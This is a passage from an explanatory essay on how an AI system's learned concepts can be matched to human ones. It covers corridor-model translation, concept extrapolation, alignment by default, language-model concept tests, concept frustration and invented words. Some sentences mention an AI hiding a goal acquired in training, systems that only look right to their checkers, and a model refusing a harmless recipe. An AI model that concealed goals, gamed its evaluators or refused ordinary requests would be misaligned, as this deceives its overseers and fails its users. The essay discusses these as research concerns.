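De Blanc tested this on an agent in a corridor. In the agent's old model, the corridor has four cells, and its goal is to stand in the rightmost cell. It can move left or right and see whether it is at the left end, the right end, or somewhere between. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. This was the best mapping that de Blanc's program found in ten attempts:

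| Cell in the new model | Corresponding cell in the old model |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 (middle) | 2 or 3, with about equal probability |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 |

The new right-hand end corresponds to the old one, so the agent should go there, as most people would expect.

The method doesn't have enough information to match the middle cell to a single old cell. Any mapping that treats it as old cell 2 has a mirror image that treats it as old cell 3, with exactly the same total mismatch. The agent therefore treats it as an equal mix of the two, which describes it badly. Moving right from the middle cell always leads to cell 4, but the translated prediction gives that result a probability of only about 36%.

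The ambiguity doesn't matter for the original goal, since neither old cell 2 nor old cell 3 is the right-hand end. But suppose the goal had been to stand in old cell 2. The agent would then give the middle cell a utility of about 0.5, although nothing in either model makes standing there half a success. The 0.5 comes from a tie between two translations, one of which makes the middle cell a complete success and the other a complete failure.

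The program also found several local optima, mappings that no small adjustment could improve. An agent that stopped at one of these might adopt a worse translation without any sign that a better one existed. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models. It also uses only the structure of the two models, not information about why anyone wanted the agent at the end of the corridor.

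### When the usual features come apart

Optimisation and a change of world model can both separate features that always went together in familiar cases. The old concept then doesn't determine which of those features matters. Stuart Armstrong calls this breakdown model splintering, and he calls his proposed remedy concept extrapolation.

Suppose every labelled weed in the garden spread quickly and grew without anyone sowing it. The machine now encounters mint, which the gardener planted and which is taking over the bed. The old labels fit both a concept of *weed* that includes the mint because it spreads quickly and one that excludes it because someone planted it.

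| Plant | "Spreads quickly" | "Nobody sowed it" |
|---|---|---|
| Unsown bindweed | Weed | Weed |
| Sown lettuce | Not a weed | Not a weed |
| Sown mint | Weed | Not a weed |
| Unsown, slow-growing poppy | Not a weed | Weed |

An ordinary classifier would learn one extension, or some mixture of both, and apply it without warning. Armstrong wants the machine to search new, unlabelled cases for ones where the features no longer occur together, and to construct the different extensions that fit what it has already learned. The machine can act when the extensions agree, and otherwise it can either choose an action that is acceptable under all of them, such as putting the mint in a pot, or ask the gardener.

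This uses her time well, because one question about mint can be more useful than a thousand more labels for bindweed. But it has the same weakness as other methods that rely on a pool of candidates. If she cares about whether a plant is poisonous to her dog, and no candidate is based on that, the extensions could all agree on a plant and be wrong. The machine also has to detect the new case before it acts.

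### When people have to decide

Sometimes there is a correct way to extend a concept, even if nobody has found it yet. A quantum model may not contain atoms as separate objects, for example, but it still contains a counterpart to temperature, a quantity that predicts how a thermometer will respond and which way heat will flow. The structure of the world determines this counterpart, as it does for other scientific concepts that survive a new theory, so an agent can be right or wrong about it.

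Death is harder to define. For most of history, a person's breathing, heartbeat and brain function stopped within minutes of one another, so nobody needed to say which of them defined death. Mechanical ventilators then made it possible to keep the heart beating after the brain had permanently stopped working. In 1968, a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed treating such patients as dead, and many countries later adopted a criterion based on the brain. New Jersey still makes an exception for people whose religion rejects this criterion.

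Doctors can discover whether a brain will recover, but they can't use the same methods to determine whether a patient with a beating heart and no brain function is dead in the sense people meant in 1800, because the earlier use of the word didn't have to cover such cases. Part of the question was how people should handle organ donation, treatment and mourning. A machine that extended the old concept to the closest match in its new model would be making that choice for them.

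A practical test is to explain the new facts to people and see whether their answers converge. If they do, and still converge when people hear the facts in a different order, there is probably something for the machine to learn. Better prediction won't produce an answer if informed people still disagree, or if the explanation undermines the values they would use to judge, as it may for someone whose morality depends on ghosts.

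People who write contracts have long faced this problem, because they can't foresee every case. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) describes two of their solutions. They can plan to renegotiate when they learn more, or let a third party, such as a court, fill the gap. Either could work for a machine's concepts, as long as the machine keeps the choice open until someone makes it. For example, if a gardener hasn't decided whether mint is a weed, the machine could move it to a pot instead of composting it, so that she can still choose to keep it.

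## Ways to bring a learned concept closer to the intended one

A gardener who wants a machine to recognise weeds can try to teach it the concept from scratch, or she can hope that it has already learned the right concept while learning to predict the world, and then only has to indicate which one she means. *Alignment By Default* (Wentworth, 2020) describes how the second route could work for human values without anyone inventing a special method.

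### Alignment by default

Wentworth gives about a 10% chance that developers will end up with a system that pursues human values if they simply keep training larger networks on more data.

In the first, a network trained only to predict learns human concepts because it lacks the compute to simulate every molecule and has to summarise instead. Some vision networks, for example, have a single neuron, or one direction in their internal space, that responds to trees. Wentworth expects something similar for human values, which he regards as a property of people, much as a branching pattern is a property of trees. He gave a 70% chance that a broad class of predictors would represent values in some simple form, though he later said that by "values" he had mainly meant the things people care about.

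In the second stage, developers train the system on data about what people want, but such data are always a proxy for it. The gardener's labels follow her intended concept except where she mistakes a wildflower seedling for a weed. If the intended concept is already in the network and easy to use, the quickest way to fit the labels is to use it. The system then treats what people want as a rough guide to the labels. The developers had meant the labels to be a guide to what people want, but the system still ends up using the concept they intended.

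This works only while the process that produced the labels is harder to fit than the concept. Suppose the network contains a million concepts, so that picking one takes about 20 bits. Each label supplies at most one bit, so the gardener needs at least 20 labels to identify the concept she means. Suppose also that 2% of her labels are wildflower mistakes, each favouring the wrong concept by 5.6 bits as before, and that adding the wildflower as an exception takes 30 bits. Six mistakes are then enough to outweigh those 30 bits. She will have made six after about 300 labels, so the machine will learn her mistakes if she gives it many more than that.

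Wentworth acknowledges that this window may not exist. It may also shrink as predictors improve. A network that has learned a lot about people may already represent what this gardener would pull up. The exception might then add only 5 bits instead of 30, and a single mistake would be enough to offset them. The training that makes the intended concept easy to find can also make a human simulator easy to find.

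He put the chance of the second stage succeeding, given the first, at only 10–20%. Most goals people train systems on are so far from what they want that a little data would reveal the difference. People could try many goals and keep the systems that seem to behave well, but that favours systems that look right to the people checking, whether or not those systems behave well. Some readers were more worried that a system would develop a goal of its own during training and hide it.

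If alignment by default worked, the result would be unusually good. The system would be pursuing a basically correct model of human values, so it could help design its successors without small errors growing from one generation to the next. But nobody could be sure it had worked, and Wentworth roughly halves his estimate of its chance of working in the long term.

### What language models change

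The networks that encouraged Wentworth in 2020 had learned from pictures. A language model learns from text in which people use the word *weed* in many situations, so the gardener can pick out the concept by using the word. She no longer needs hundreds of labels if the model applies the word as she would. There is little reason to doubt that it does in ordinary cases, and researchers have looked for mismatches in unusual ones.

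One encouraging result comes from *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025), which used situations where a rule's wording and purpose can conflict. In one, a flat has a rule against shoes to keep the floor clean. People consider both wording and purpose when they judge whether somebody has broken such a rule. The study found evidence that language models do so similarly, though their answers varied less than people's.

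The results were worse for moral judgements. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) changed the meaning of 30 short moral scenarios while keeping the wording almost the same. In one changed scenario, a person cut off an elder's beard "to shave him" instead of "to shame him". People and a language model, GPT-4o-mini, then rated how moral each action was. The table shows the average ratings for one pair of scenarios, with standard deviations in brackets.

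| Scenario | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Always pays off debts before buying things for themselves | 2.56 (1.46) | 3.70 (0.14) |
| Always pays off debts before buying food for their children | −0.32 (2.34) | 3.81 (0.06) |

People's average fell by almost three points, while the model's rose slightly. People also disagreed more about the second version, while the model's answers became even more uniform. The model seems to have responded to the familiar virtue of paying one's debts without taking the hungry children into account. GPT-4o-mini was a small model even in 2025, so this is poor evidence about the best models of 2026. But the design is good for testing them, because a model can't do well by recognising a scenario from its training data.

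Judges have begun to ask language models what words mean. In one American insurance case, the outcome depended on whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as landscaping, and a judge consulted a model about the ordinary meaning of "landscaping." *Prompting from the bench* (2025) argues that training on huge amounts of text isn't enough to prepare a model for this, and cites evidence that models' interpretations depend heavily on how the question is phrased.

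*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) raises a different objection, that the judge's question assumes a single correct answer. If 60% of people would call the trampoline landscaping and 40% wouldn't, a model that always says yes agrees with the majority but hides the disagreement. A better model could report the split. This matters most to the gardener in borderline cases, where she would want to know that a plant's status is doubtful before the machine pulls it up.

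The first stage of Wentworth's argument therefore looks stronger than it did in 2020, at least for systems that learn from human text. These systems have some version of most everyday concepts. Their remaining errors are localized, and researchers have proposed several ways to find and correct them.

### Training on human similarity judgements

Vision networks tend to be better at fine distinctions, such as between dog breeds, than at broad ones. One standard network placed lizards close to some plants and fruits because of their texture, colour or background. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) corrected errors like this using people's choices of the odd one out among three pictures.

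Human choices are expensive to collect, so the researchers used a fairly small set to generate a much larger one.

1. They took a strong vision network and learned a linear adjustment, *x*′ = *Wx* + *b*, that made its similarities between 1,854 objects match people's choices, including how uncertain people were. A penalty kept *W* close to a plain rescaling, so that the network would keep its fine distinctions.
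2. They used this adjusted network, the teacher, to sort a large collection of photographs into clusters. They then drew triplets with two pictures from one cluster and one from another, and recorded the teacher's probability for each possible choice.
3. They trained other networks to reproduce these probabilities, with a penalty for changing too much in the process.

The teacher's choices matched people's 61.7% of the time, not far below the maximum of 66.7% possible given how often people disagreed with one another. To test the other networks, the researchers collected new choices from 473 people. The table shows how often the networks matched the majority's choice, and how often one person matched the majority of the others. Guessing would score 33%.

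| Type of triplet | Networks before | Networks after | One person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three broadly different things | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Three things of the same kind | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Two things of one kind and one of another | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

The improvement was largest for broad distinctions, where some networks had been barely better than chance. On these, the retrained networks matched the majority's choice more often than the typical person did, which is possible because individuals often disagree with the majority. Two Gemini models that handle both text and images did about as well as the better networks had before retraining, so learning from language alone had not closed the gap.

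The changes also helped with other tasks. When the networks learned categories from one labelled picture each, they improved in 32 of 40 comparisons. Their accuracy on a set of photographs that usually fool networks rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. Their uncertainty also became more like people's. On the broad triplets, its correlation with how long people took to answer rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5.

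This method addresses the problem that good predictions don't determine a representation. It moves the whole representation closer to the human one, but it doesn't identify any single concept within it, because rotating a representation leaves all the similarities unchanged. A similarity judgement also leaves out the purpose of the comparison, which determines whether a whale belongs with sharks or with cows. Muttenthaler and colleagues point out that their models ignore context, that people from different cultures may judge similarity differently, and that human judgement has flaws a technical system might do better without.

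### Noticing that a concept is missing

Sometimes people choose the concepts themselves. A concept bottleneck model first estimates a value for each concept on a fixed, named list, then predicts the answer from those values alone. Labels for the concepts help prevent reasoning shortcuts, but they can't help with a concept that nobody put on the list.

Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, propose a way to detect the omission. They imagine someone who believes the Earth is flat and navigates by two concepts, the distance to the North Pole and the distance to the South Pole. She expects that getting closer to one pole means getting further from the other. Then she dives into the ocean and gets closer to both. Her two concepts are fine, but she needs a third, depth, to explain why both distances shrank.

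The method looks for this pattern of signs. Let *Z* be the similarity between two known concepts inside a network, and let *S*₁ and *S*₂ be their similarities to some feature that isn't on the list. The three are frustrated, a term borrowed from the physics of magnets, if

sign(*Z*) ≠ sign(*S*₁ × *S*₂).

The two distances have a negative similarity to each other. Each also has a negative similarity to depth, *S*₁ and *S*₂, so the product *S*₁ × *S*₂ is positive and doesn't match the sign of the similarity between the distances. The strength of the frustration is the size of this product. If the similarities to depth were −0.8 and −0.5, the strength would be 0.4. A sparse autoencoder supplies the candidate features, and the method picks the one with the strongest frustration.

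These similarities give more weight to directions that affect the network's answer. The weighting uses *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability the network assigns to one of two answers. This is 0.25 when *p* is 0.5 and about 0.01 when *p* is 0.99 or 0.01, so borderline cases count most.

Parisini and colleagues also derive how much a missing concept costs when everything is normally distributed and effects simply add up. The best possible accuracy using only the known concepts is

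½ + arctan(*s*)/π,

where *s* is the strength of the signal in the known concepts relative to everything they can't account for. If *s* is 1, the accuracy is 75%. A missing concept that is correlated with the known ones changes *s*. If it reinforces them and raises *s* to 1.4, accuracy rises to 80%, and if it works against them and lowers *s* to 0.6, accuracy falls to 67%.

In 600 artificial datasets, frustration made concept bottleneck models less accurate. An ordinary network without a concept bottleneck did about as well with frustration as when the missing concept reinforced the known ones. The weighted score was higher with frustration, but an unweighted version could not reliably detect it.

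The researchers then tried two real tasks. The first was to detect sarcasm in 28,000 headlines using positive and negative sentiment, but not the intensity of the sentiment. The second was to tell gulls from terns using the colour of their upper parts and the shape of their bodies, but not their wing pattern. In both tasks, adding the missing concept reduced the frustration between the other two.

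That result is weak. Both tests gave a *p*-value of 0.0488, just below the usual 0.05 threshold, and the ten models behind each test were trained on mostly the same data. The researchers also knew which concept was missing, since they had chosen it because it formed a frustrated triple. They haven't yet used the score to discover a concept nobody had thought of.

The score also can't detect every omission. A missing concept, such as *poisonous to dogs*, causes no frustration if it has no connection with the concepts on the gardener's list or only reinforces them.

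### New words for old and new concepts

A system may have the right concept but no convenient name for it. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose inventing words, both for human concepts that people want to convey to a machine and for machine concepts that people want to learn. Their premise is that human and machine concepts differ even where the names match. Calling part of a network its "sentiment neuron" encourages people to assume that it responds to what they mean by sentiment, while a new name would remind them to check.

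One method adds a new word to a language model's vocabulary. A model represents each word as a list of numbers, and training adjusts only the numbers for the new word, using pairs of better and worse answers to prompts that contain it. The rest of the model doesn't change, so it behaves exactly as before when the word is absent.

One of their new words is used to request variety. They had a model repeatedly guess a whole number from 1 to 9. Random guessing would find a particular number within ten guesses 69% of the time. Without the word, the model nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses found the number only about 20% of the time on average. With the word in the prompt, its guesses became far more varied.

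Another word captures what the model itself rates as a good answer. When asked for an answer that was extremely good in this sense, the model gave answers it rated 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 when asked for the opposite. The difference in ratings is small, but in one case asking for the opposite made the model refuse to give a recipe for tiramisu on safety grounds.

A follow-up paper, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025), trained words for seven simple concepts, such as short answers, flattery and wrong answers. It measured how far each word moved the model from its usual behaviour towards that word's training examples. On average, the words covered 92% of the distance, though the word for long answers covered only 36%.

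The model could also describe what its new words meant, without any training on descriptions. Replacing each word with a summary of these descriptions covered 83% of the distance on average. Single-word synonyms did much worse, and some were baffling. For example, the model gave "lack" as a synonym for a word that produced one-sentence answers. Asking for "a lack answer" did shorten its replies, from an average of 43 sentences to 16, and also shortened those of a different, larger model. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms.

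A test can miss the difference between two concepts, as the word for wrong answers shows. The model described the word as meaning incomplete, incoherent or random answers. The summary accordingly contained instructions to reply with random words, leave answers unfinished or refuse to engage. The summary covered 127% of the distance, so by this measure it did better than the real examples of wrong answers. But a teacher who wants plausible wrong answers for a multiple-choice exam has no use for random words. The score couldn't separate *mistaken* from *nonsensical*, but the difference is obvious from the description.

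New words help most when the system has a suitable concept and English has no precise name for it. The examples still determine what a new word means, so their ambiguity remains. If the gardener trained a word on her own labels, its meaning could include her mistake about the wildflower. The model's description might then mention the seedlings, giving her a chance to notice the mistake.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim doubt that larger models will make any of this unnecessary. They expect the gap between human and machine concepts to widen as machines surpass people, since people don't yet know how to do what such machines will do. Their best example also suggests that people can learn machine concepts. Earlier research extracted new chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to four of the world's top grandmasters.

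### Asking about the cases where candidates disagree

A gardener with two candidate concepts can often choose between them with one good question, as she could with the mint. Such a question has the greatest advantage over random examples when the candidates are nearly the same. If they disagree about 1% of plants, she would have to label 459 random plants to have a 99% chance of including at least one on which they disagree. A machine that compares the candidates first can select such a plant for her to label.

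In a check of this kind, Muttenthaler and colleagues found cases where a network retrained on human judgements disagreed with one that had not been, and asked people which choice was right. Every participant agreed more often with the retrained network. This is stronger evidence than a high average score, because both networks would do well on easy triplets, which can't be used to tell which network is closer to people.

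This study supports only part of the method. The researchers used people's answers to compare two finished networks, not to choose between concepts during training or to improve a network further. The questions were also about similarity, where people's own judgment is the standard. But people can be wrong about whether a diamond is still in its vault, and asking them about the cases where a truthful reporter and a human simulator disagree would favour the simulator.

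The gardener can reduce this problem by asking for more information than a label before she answers. For example, the machine could show her what the seedling will look like in June, or that it is poisonous to dogs. Her answer would come closer to the informed judgement that defines the intended concept. But the machine has to predict which facts would matter to her, and the facts it selects can also influence her answer.

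*Constituting What Counts*, a philosophical proposal from 2026, would have people decide which lasting things a scene contains and have the machine work out what is happening to them. People would get the first task because they are accountable for what the system does and have a stake in it, not because machines couldn't do it. This division might keep the machine's reasoning tied to what people care about, but the paper's abstract reports no test of it.

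### If there is no short translation

All these methods assume that a system can represent something close to the human concept. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth considers what would follow if a very capable system couldn't, either because human concepts had no faithful translation into its ontology or because any such translation would be too long to fit in the system.

Nearly every technical plan for making AI safe would then fail. Developers couldn't give the system human values, because it would have no way to represent them. It couldn't reliably follow instructions, because it wouldn't accurately represent what the words mean. People who examined its internals would find at best rough correlations with their own concepts, and these would fail in new situations. Even a system with the goal of keeping humans around would use its own concept of *human*, and might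 replace us with something that fit that concept and used fewer resources.

In that world, Wentworth thinks a 99% chance of catastrophe would be a reasonable estimate, though he describes the argument as oversimplified. In a less extreme version, a faithful translation exists but is so long that developers would need great precision to instil it. If most human concepts have short, faithful translations, all the plans become possible again, though none is certain to work. He gives the bad case a probability of about 10–20%.

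If there is no short translation, a new word has nothing suitable to refer to, and none of the candidates that a machine asks about will be close to what the gardener means. Training on human judgements might still improve the match where people test it, but leave it wrong elsewhere. We would expect good results on such tests if a short translation exists, but good results don't prove that one does.

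How well a system translates a human concept may also depend on the concept. If Yudkowsky is right about reflective concepts, a system could have an excellent translation of *tree* and a poor one of human values. The experiments with similarity judgements and new words mostly concern objects and simple features of text, so they provide little evidence on the concepts that worry him most.

Yudkowsky also doubts that current kinds of training can reliably aim a system at a short, adequate translation of what its builders want, even if the system contains one. He guessed that this was the larger part of his disagreement with Wentworth.

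Wentworth replied that they probably don't disagree much about this, because he doesn't expect ordinary training to aim a system reliably either. He hopes other techniques will. In one, which he calls retargeting the search, people would find the part of a system that searches for ways to reach a goal and connect it directly to the chosen concept. This would avoid relying on labels to pick the goal, but the system must have a search process that people can find, and they must be able to recognise the concept.

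One participant in the discussion thought that AIs would represent human values in order to predict people, but saw no reason why those representations should be related to what the AIs themselves want. The representations would still be a good starting point if somebody found a way to make an AI pursue a chosen goal.

The methods in this section do little to help with aiming a system at a concept. The new word for *short* specifies what kind of answer a language model should give, but the model gives short answers because its developers had already trained it to follow prompts. Similarly, a vision network that groups lizards with other animals has a better concept of *animal*, but it has no goals concerning animals. A developer could improve a system's concepts in all these ways and still have to solve Yudkowsky's second problem.
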